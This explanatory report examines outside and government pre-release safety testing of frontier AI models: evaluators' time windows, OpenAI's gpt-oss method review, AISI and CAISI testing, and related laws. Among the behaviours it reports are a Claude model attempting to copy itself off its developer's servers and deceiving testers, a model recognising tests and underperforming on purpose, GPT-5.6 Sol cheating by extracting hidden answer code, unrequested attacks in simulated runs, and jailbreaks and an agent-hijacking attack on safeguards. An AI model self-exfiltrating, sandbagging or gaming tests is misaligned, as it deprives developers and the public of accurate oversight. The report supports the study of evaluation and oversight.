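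Apollo's advice also covered use inside Anthropic, where its effect is even less clear. Anthropic says it reviewed internal and external pilot use of the model before launch, but doesn't say which snapshots people were using. If employees were already using the early version, the advice came too late to affect the decision to let them use it.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to, in some cases, days. OpenAI replied that it had made the process more efficient, partly through automated tests.

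The disclosed access times support part of that report. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from system cards and evaluators' reports, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This is a large drop, although the GPT-4 figure measures how early recruitment began, not how long any one tester had the model.

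METR then got more time. It wrote that it evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released days after the newspaper's report, "over only three weeks". OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, which would be the same period if OpenAI counted working days. METR also spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 that summer. It received its first version of the model on 10 July and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

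Even that schedule left OpenAI only six days to respond to the results. It had four with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025. In a few days a company can correct a system card, tighten a filter or postpone the launch, but it can't do much retraining unless it postpones. Anthropic's Opus 4 is an example. The model would usually continue an attempt to copy itself off the company's servers if one appeared to be under way. Anthropic added targeted training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model.

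Evaluators have tried to set a minimum testing time. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which at least 20 business days are often necessary to assess a substantially new system. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives a similar figure. Of the models miclchen lists, GPT-5 came closest, with four weeks between METR's first access and the launch.

### When the tester can't reach a conclusion

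Two evaluations in 2026 ended without the result the tester had set out to get. In the first, Apollo received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic planned to launch within days. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

Models have become harder to test in this way because they increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports strong signs of this in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo examined in September 2025. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it, so the evaluator has to build more realistic scenarios or find another way to interpret good behaviour. This work is slow and often can't start until the evaluator has seen the model.

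Declining to assess Opus 4.6 was more honest than passing it after a hurried look, but it gave Anthropic nothing to act on. A company that delays a release only when a tester reports a problem will treat an inconclusive review the same as a clean one. An inconclusive review can affect a release only if the company has decided beforehand to require a favorable finding.

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended mostly on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

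| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, and that its software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. The judgement may well be right, but it is less independent than a robust measurement by METR would have been.

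METR published its findings on 26 June 2026. OpenAI released Sol to a group of "trusted partners" the same day, according to R&D World, and the public release followed on 9 July. OpenAI must have read the findings by 26 June, because its lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text. The findings therefore came early enough to inform the decision on the public release, and the public had 13 days to read them beforehand. It is less clear whether they could have affected the release to partners. METR did not find a reason to stop either release.

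METR acknowledged in the post that it had focused on what Sol could do, not on whether it had dangerous aims. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its misbehavior. METR wrote that testing before release cannot settle that question without deep access to a company's internal systems. It also warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

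### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

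Astra was an unusual model to test so briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI spent several weeks gathering more evidence before giving that rating. SecureBio was testing for biological risk, not hacking, so we can't infer from its four days how long other outside testers had. Neither METR nor Apollo lists a published evaluation of Astra from before its release.

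METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 and published a summary of its findings on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic may have seen the findings before the public did.

The table shows access times for other models, mostly from miclchen's list. A blank means the published accounts used for the table don't include that information.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Public release | Stated effect |
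|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 12 September 2024 | |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 27 February 2025 | |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 16 April 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo | | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic changed the training but says it had seen the fault itself |
| GPT-5 | METR | three weeks | 7 August 2025 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | under a week | 29 September 2025 | |
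| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | two weeks | 18 November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | under 12 days | 5 February 2026 | No formal assessment to act on |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 23 April 2026 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | | 9 July 2026 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 business days | September 2026 | |

The last column is nearly empty, but most of these evaluations found nothing alarming, and companies may have made small corrections they never described.

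### The companies' case for short windows

Companies can argue that the last few weeks are only a small part of the testing. Anthropic tested Opus 4 throughout its training, including versions without safety training, and its staff could report problems while there was still time to fix them. OpenAI describes internal and external attempts to break Astra's safeguards, new rounds of automated attacks, and checks that attacks from earlier testing no longer worked. If a company has examined a model for months, an outsider's final week may add little. Giving outsiders longer access also costs money and increases the risk of a leak.

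The Opus 4 case partly supports this argument, because Anthropic's own tests found the main fault. Short tests by outsiders can also be useful. Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose. Automation helps most when the tester already has a suitable test and only needs to run it on a new version.

But continuous testing by the company doesn't give an outsider time to look for anything the company missed. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessors can bring a fresh perspective by choosing their own methods, and evaluators need time to adapt those methods to an unfamiliar model. Testing a model against old attacks can't reveal a new kind of attack. In the 2026 cases, METR had plenty of data on Sol but couldn't settle what the cheating meant, and Apollo needed experiments for Opus 4.6 that did not yet exist,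 so running the tests was not the main obstacle there either.

Earlier testing also can't replace a test of the final version. Anthropic could have asked Apollo to repeat its tests on the finished Opus 4 before the launch. Apollo repeated them within about four weeks of the launch using tests it already had, so a retest was practical, though it might have delayed the release. Anthropic would then have learned, while it could still act, that the deception persisted under strong prompts.

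Apollo Research now argues that outsiders should examine a model's training, including its intermediate versions, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. With Opus 4, such a review could have established when Anthropic found the missing dataset and whether Apollo's warning changed what Anthropic did. Apollo plans to carry out these reviews itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. The reviews would require companies to give outsiders access months before launch and show them much of what they now keep secret.

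## The outside review of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone could download. It wanted to know how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. Three outside parties reviewed OpenAI's unpublished method for testing this while the company could still change it. OpenAI acted on half of their recommendations and released both models on 5 August.

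OpenAI and METR, one of the reviewers, have both described what happened to the recommendations, so the public knows more about what came of this review than of most others. But OpenAI asked only about its method, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the models.

### Why OpenAI could not take the weights back

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. A company that offers a model only as a service keeps the weights on servers it controls, so if it finds a fault after launch, it can tighten a filter, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, people can copy them to their own machines and alter them. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, but they fit in a file of only about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single powerful chip.

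OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release it could neither add protections nor revoke anyone's access. Sam Altman wrote in July that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI therefore can't recall the copies if a review after release finds a problem, or if one is found through the $500,000 contest for finding new safety problems that it announced on launch day in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

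OpenAI publicly committed to releasing the model fairly early. On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that an open-weight model would come out within months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*. He promised to evaluate it before release and to do "extra work" because people would modify it, VentureBeat reported. The company also had a competitive reason to release the model. After the success of open models from China's DeepSeek, Altman had said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune (2025).

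But on 11 July, Altman postponed the launch, which had been planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, as writing that "this one can't be deprecated". At that point a bad finding could still have delayed the release, and perhaps stopped it.

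### Retraining a model to see how dangerous it gets

Developers of open models had usually tested how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this measures only the version the company releases, which a determined attacker can retrain. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves and kept the retrained versions private. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

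They compared the retrained versions with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. The extra training in hacking made little difference. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

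Although a high score in an experiment like this would show that a model is dangerous, a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Wallace and colleagues conceded that their limited training data and simple tools might have kept them from reaching the model's full ability. Outside advice on getting more out of the model was therefore worth having, particularly before the final experiments.

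### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how well AI agents can hack. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini, another of its models. It also held a one-hour session where they could question the paper's authors. Besides reviewing the paper, SecureBio ran its own tests on a retrained gpt-oss.

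OpenAI set narrow terms for the review's recommendations. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and concern either additional tests or better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could get. An earlier version of the terms also covered safeguards.

Neither organisation has said how many days the reviewers worked, though OpenAI later described a "multi-week process". Fourteen business days is nearly three weeks, which is about how long OpenAI postponed the launch. The review may have been one reason for the delay, but without the review's dates, the similar lengths could easily be a coincidence.

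The review came early enough to affect the analysis, because OpenAI took the recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review of its method because few outsiders have the equipment and expertise to repeat the retraining. That is a fair reason for doing the retraining in-house, but it doesn't explain why only SecureBio tested the result.

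### Protocols, refusals and an undisclosed threshold

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. It later published its own count of what OpenAI had done with them.

| Subject of METR's recommendations | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | none made |
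| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a set of laboratory instructions. METR focused on it because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten expert scores. If OpenAI was relying on that result to judge a model below the threshold, the result had to be reliable. METR asked for checks on the test and for training exercises that resembled it more closely.

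OpenAI followed both pieces of METR's advice. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. It also added training in finding errors in protocols, and a new test built from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online. The correction to ProtocolQA lowered the models' scores, while the extra training could have raised those of gpt-oss. The retrained model still fell short of the experts on both tests. METR's advice gave people better reason to trust OpenAI's conclusion, but there is no sign that the advice changed that conclusion.

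METR's second urgent recommendation was that OpenAI separate refusals from lack of knowledge, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. On one set of long questions about biological threats, for example, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert score. OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which showed how much of the change came from compliance alone.

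OpenAI did not fully act on the urgent request for other information. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model High and the reasons for them. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA added to its other tests, but otherwise replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had recorded them in advance. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

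This was arguably the most important of the six. Without the criteria, an outsider can check that OpenAI measured the model's abilities competently but can't tell what score would have led OpenAI to withhold the model. Publishing them would also have made it harder for OpenAI to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

The model card explains why OpenAI declined three other urgent recommendations. These probably came from the other reviewers, since METR considers all six of its own at least partly addressed.

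- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from repeating it on all of them.
- Another recommendation was to compare open and closed models by counting each refusal as a zero and filling the gaps with the open model's answers. OpenAI replied that closed models had rarely refused the harmless questions it used as stand-ins, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.
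- The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a source of evidence that no other test provided, and considered broader changes to its criteria out of scope for this release.

The last of these might have affected the rating. ProtocolQA was one of the few biology tests on which the retrained model still scored below the experts, so dropping it could have brought the model closer to High. OpenAI may still have been right to keep it, and the company's new laboratory test supported the same conclusion. But outsiders can't tell how much the choice mattered, because OpenAI has not published how it combines the scores.

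### Reviewing the method and approving the release

METR wrote that it did not evaluate "the merits of releasing" the model's weights. OpenAI had asked it to judge whether the company had stated its thresholds clearly and gathered the evidence properly, but not whether the thresholds were valid. The review's scope also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

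A method review could still have stopped the release indirectly. If better training had pushed gpt-oss over the High threshold, OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards strong enough to contain the risk, and the company had no reliable way to keep safeguards on a model that others could retrain. The recommendations also went beyond the researchers to the Safety Advisory Group, which assessed the risk. But a reviewer who accepted the method and still thought the release unwise had no place in the process to say so. Haringey's residents were in a similar position when the council asked them only how to share out a cut.

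The decision also depended on how much gpt-oss would add to the dangerous abilities of open models already available. SecureBio found that a retrained gpt-oss generally did better than a DeepSeek model, the strongest open one at the time. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out. OpenAI alone compared them with gpt-oss, and it concluded that releasing its model would not significantly advance the field. That may well be correct, but the outside evidence on this point was less reassuring than OpenAI's conclusion.

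Wallace and colleagues warned about this kind of reasoning in their own paper. If each developer judges its model only against those already released, open models could reach a dangerous level in small steps, without any single release looking reckless. METR's terms did not cover whether that was a good reason to hold back gpt-oss, since that is a question about the release.

OpenAI sometimes claims more for the review than METR does. In the model card, OpenAI says it engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" the method, and in November it referred to "confirmation of the claims". When the model was released, The Decoder reported that the Safety Advisory Group and external experts had reviewed the results. A reader could easily take that to mean the experts had agreed the model was safe to publish.

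### Eleven weeks between release and METR's account

METR published its summary on 23 October, 79 days after the release. Until then the public had OpenAI's account, which gave more detail than companies usually do. It included the reviewers' names, the number of recommendations and the reasons for declining three of them, but left out the 14-day limit and METR's unmet request for clear criteria.

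METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Neither organisation has explained the gap. Approval may have taken a long time, or METR may have been busy. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers its work on GPT-5 but doesn't mention the gpt-oss review. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes the October post as a summary of METR's "input" to OpenAI's risk assessment, a modest term that is probably accurate.

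To give the public any chance of influencing the model's release, METR would have had to publish before it, perhaps during the July postponement. If METR had published on 5 August, people would already have been downloading the model, but journalists could have asked OpenAI about its criteria while the company was answering questions about safety at the launch. Academic scrutiny came even later, when *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

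### What the number of adopted recommendations hides

OpenAI reported receiving 22 recommendations and acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked urgent. This is good evidence that OpenAI read them and had time to respond. It probably would not have built new training data or rerun its models in response to a review arranged purely for show.

The totals are inconsistent. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the overall total leaves five for the other two reviewers, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the urgent total leaves six. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that overlapped. OpenAI and METR also disagree about how many of METR's recommendations were adopted. METR says OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from the request for criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR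 lists as partly addressed. There is no published explanation for eight of the 11 recommendations OpenAI didn't act on, although METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for declining the ones METR had made.

A count also gives every change the same weight. METR asked for graphs showing how scores rise when the model gets more computing time or more attempts, and gave OpenAI full credit after finding them for one biology test. The paper also has a curve for hacking challenges. Drawing a graph from existing experiments takes a few hours, while adding training data and rerunning the experiments takes far longer. Postponing the launch could have let rivals gain ground on OpenAI.

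OpenAI's terms also excluded advice that would have prevented the release or delayed it for months. Reviewers could not recommend a six-month laboratory study of novices, because it would not fit into 14 business days, and advice to keep the weights private was out of scope. Such limits are reasonable if a company wants practical help. But OpenAI adopted 11 of the 22 recommendations made under them, which shows only how it treated advice compatible with a release in the near future, not how it would have treated a recommendation to wait.

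It would be more informative to know how each change affected the results and whether any score moved towards the threshold. Comparing the early draft with the published paper could begin to show this. METR had both, and its post originally mentioned differences between them when discussing the missing criteria. METR removed the reference at the request of OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential, and says its conclusions did not change.

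## Government testing before release, and audits required by law

Most of the outside reviewers described so far work for private organisations and need a company's permission for almost everything they do. Britain and the United States also each have a government institute that examines leading models, often before the public can use them. But companies submit their models voluntarily, and neither institute can normally block a release.

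In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models, one by legal order and the other by request. It later let both return to the market without publishing its reasons. A few laws now also address outside evaluation or audits, but most don't make a release depend on the result.

### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

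By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give the center versions with reduced safeguards. Staff from other government agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company that disagrees with a finding can presumably leave its product unchanged.

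Critics doubt both CAISI's independence and its resources. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government and that its focus on national security leaves out risks such as the misuse of personal data. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically and that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time.

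### The flaws in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. Both institutes examined it, and OpenAI has described their work in more detail than companies usually do.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent and then of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again.

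OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that four rounds of this testing produced seven universal attacks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests. The early rounds used an older model, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. On launch day, it still planned to send the updated system back for more testing, so the testers may not have confirmed every patch before release.

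CAISI also had early access, which it used to learn how the system worked. It later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

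AISI's findings came early enough to change the safeguards, and OpenAI lists some of the changes, such as further training for its filters and corrections to the product's settings. CAISI found two flaws too late to affect the launch, but OpenAI repaired them quickly. Neither institute seems to have raised anything that made OpenAI consider postponing the product, and a patch costs a company far less than a delay. The case shows that OpenAI will repair what government testers find, but not what it would do if it couldn't repair something in time.

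Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, although its post also relays AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. AISI had advantages that real attackers lack, including exemption from OpenAI's bans on suspicious accounts. Some of its attacks would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro went to AISI after release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that more safety information would follow. The spokesperson didn't say whether the British or American institute had tested it. Google had given earlier Gemini models to AISI.

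Google published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, 22 days after the release. A fuller version followed on 28 April and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company on 29 August of violating its safety commitments. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, but only after 25 March.

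In its reply to the letter, Google said it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by AISI, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". This may be literally true. Google and other companies made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to TIME, they promised to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly and to explain whether and how outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. This is not a promise that AISI would test every model before release. Google would find it harder to answer the criticism that it took five months to tell the public whether AISI had seen the model.

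In April, Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, explained the missing safety report by saying that the March release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. But Google had already opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. AISI's tests could still have improved later versions, but the public would already have been using the first one, with any serious flaws it had.

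British ministers have done little to clarify this. Asked about the model in July 2025, one said that the government expected companies to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Another parliamentary question, about other companies' models, took for granted that AISI had tested Gemini 3 before release. The minister replied in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google may therefore have changed its practice, but the public usually has to learn about AISI's access from the companies.

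### Washington's voluntary framework

The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety rules. In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a review of new models before release. Hatheway wrote that one option would put intelligence and cybersecurity offices in charge, though a poor review would not necessarily block a model.

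Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a version of it on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called the signed version scaled back, but in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) described the earlier draft as nearly identical.

The signed order told agencies to build a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. It also ruled out compulsory licensing. In its opening, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* credits the administration with removing constraints on developers and rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

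Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The public would then see less of what government testers found, even though those testers would be seeing more models before release.

### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, a more capable model, and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

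The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, known software flaws. It wrote that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

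In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had also worked with US officials, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. By Anthropic's account, none found a universal jailbreak. Sexton writes that the order followed a warning from another company, which reached officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier evaluations. He cites a Wall Street Journal article that traced the decision to talks with Amazon's chief executive. If that is right, months of access for the government's testers would not have protected Anthropic, because the officials with power over the release were relying on somebody else.

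The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change and wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company.

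Anthropic had added a new classifier, a filter that blocks potentially harmful requests. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That makes the original order harder to understand. Perhaps officials had classified information that Anthropic lacked, or were less willing to accept this kind of risk. Sexton complains that the administration did not explain its decision or say what had made the model safe.

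This had a more immediate effect than any other outside intervention covered so far. It took away a model that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use, and a change to the safeguards followed. But without a published finding, people outside the government can't tell whether the new filter fixed the problem that worried officials.

### Why the government cleared GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a few partners at first because the administration had asked it to. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans beforehand. OpenAI also gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. It called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default".

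CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved a broad launch, which took place two days later. Sam Altman told reporters that three senior officials, including Lutnick and the treasury secretary, had taken part in the process. Quartz (2026) reports that he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

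None of these accounts describes the officials' concerns, the changes OpenAI made or the test results that would have satisfied the officials. A White House official disputed that there had been an approval. "No such permission is required or granted", the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. That matches the June order. Still, OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted to make, and it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because another company had recently lost its best models without breaking any published rule.

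Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an informal system without consistent rules. Companies have nowhere to appeal, and officials could favour one developer over another without anyone being able to prove it. The evidence so far doesn't establish favouritism. Sexton suspects it because Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5. However, OpenAI's next model was also held up.

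METR had no power over the launch of GPT-5.6, but it published its reasoning, including its doubts, so readers know what it measured and can disagree with it. The government had at least informal power over the launch, but the public has only an unnamed source's word that the government was satisfied. Because readers can't check CAISI's work in the same way, they learn little about the model's safety from its clearance.

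### AISI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026. AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. AISI's results became public on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, as The Next Web reported that month.

In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested without the filters that are on for customers, so its figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

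AISI tested early enough that its findings could have influenced the launch. The publication date doesn't show whether they did, because an institute may brief a company weeks before it tells the public. It would help to know when OpenAI received the results and whether it changed Astra's safeguards or its list of first customers in response. Customers who adopted the model in early September had to decide before AISI published its findings.

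### What the law requires

The clearest requirement for outside evaluation comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Before putting a model that could pose large-scale risks on the European market, signatories must include qualified independent evaluators in their assessment of it.

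A company can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator but couldn't appoint one, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception could become important because evaluators often get little notice.

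A bad finding under the code does not automatically block a release. The company still judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it has promised not to proceed if it isn't. The European Commission can disagree, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

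California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework or making false statements, but not simply because an evaluator reports a worrying result.

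Two other California bills concern outside reviewers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-designated private bodies certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer without it would not get the protection but could still release its model. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

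Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These audits can expose a company that ignores its own safety policy, and the company knows that another audit is coming. However, developers now release major models every few months, so most of the models an audit covers will already be in use, and the audit can more easily influence the next release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, private "independent verification organizations" would check developers' safety claims. Sexton explains that any organisation finding an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before each launch whether the model is safe enough to release.

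| Measure | What it provides for | Must the review precede release? | Legal effect of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, where it applies | None automatically, but the Commission can intervene |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of outside evaluators' part | No review required; disclosure due by launch | None in itself |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Voluntary certification | No | Developer may lose legal protection |
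| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | No | None in itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | No | The audit is not a condition of release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Checks by private organisations | No | Commerce secretary may suspend the model if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |

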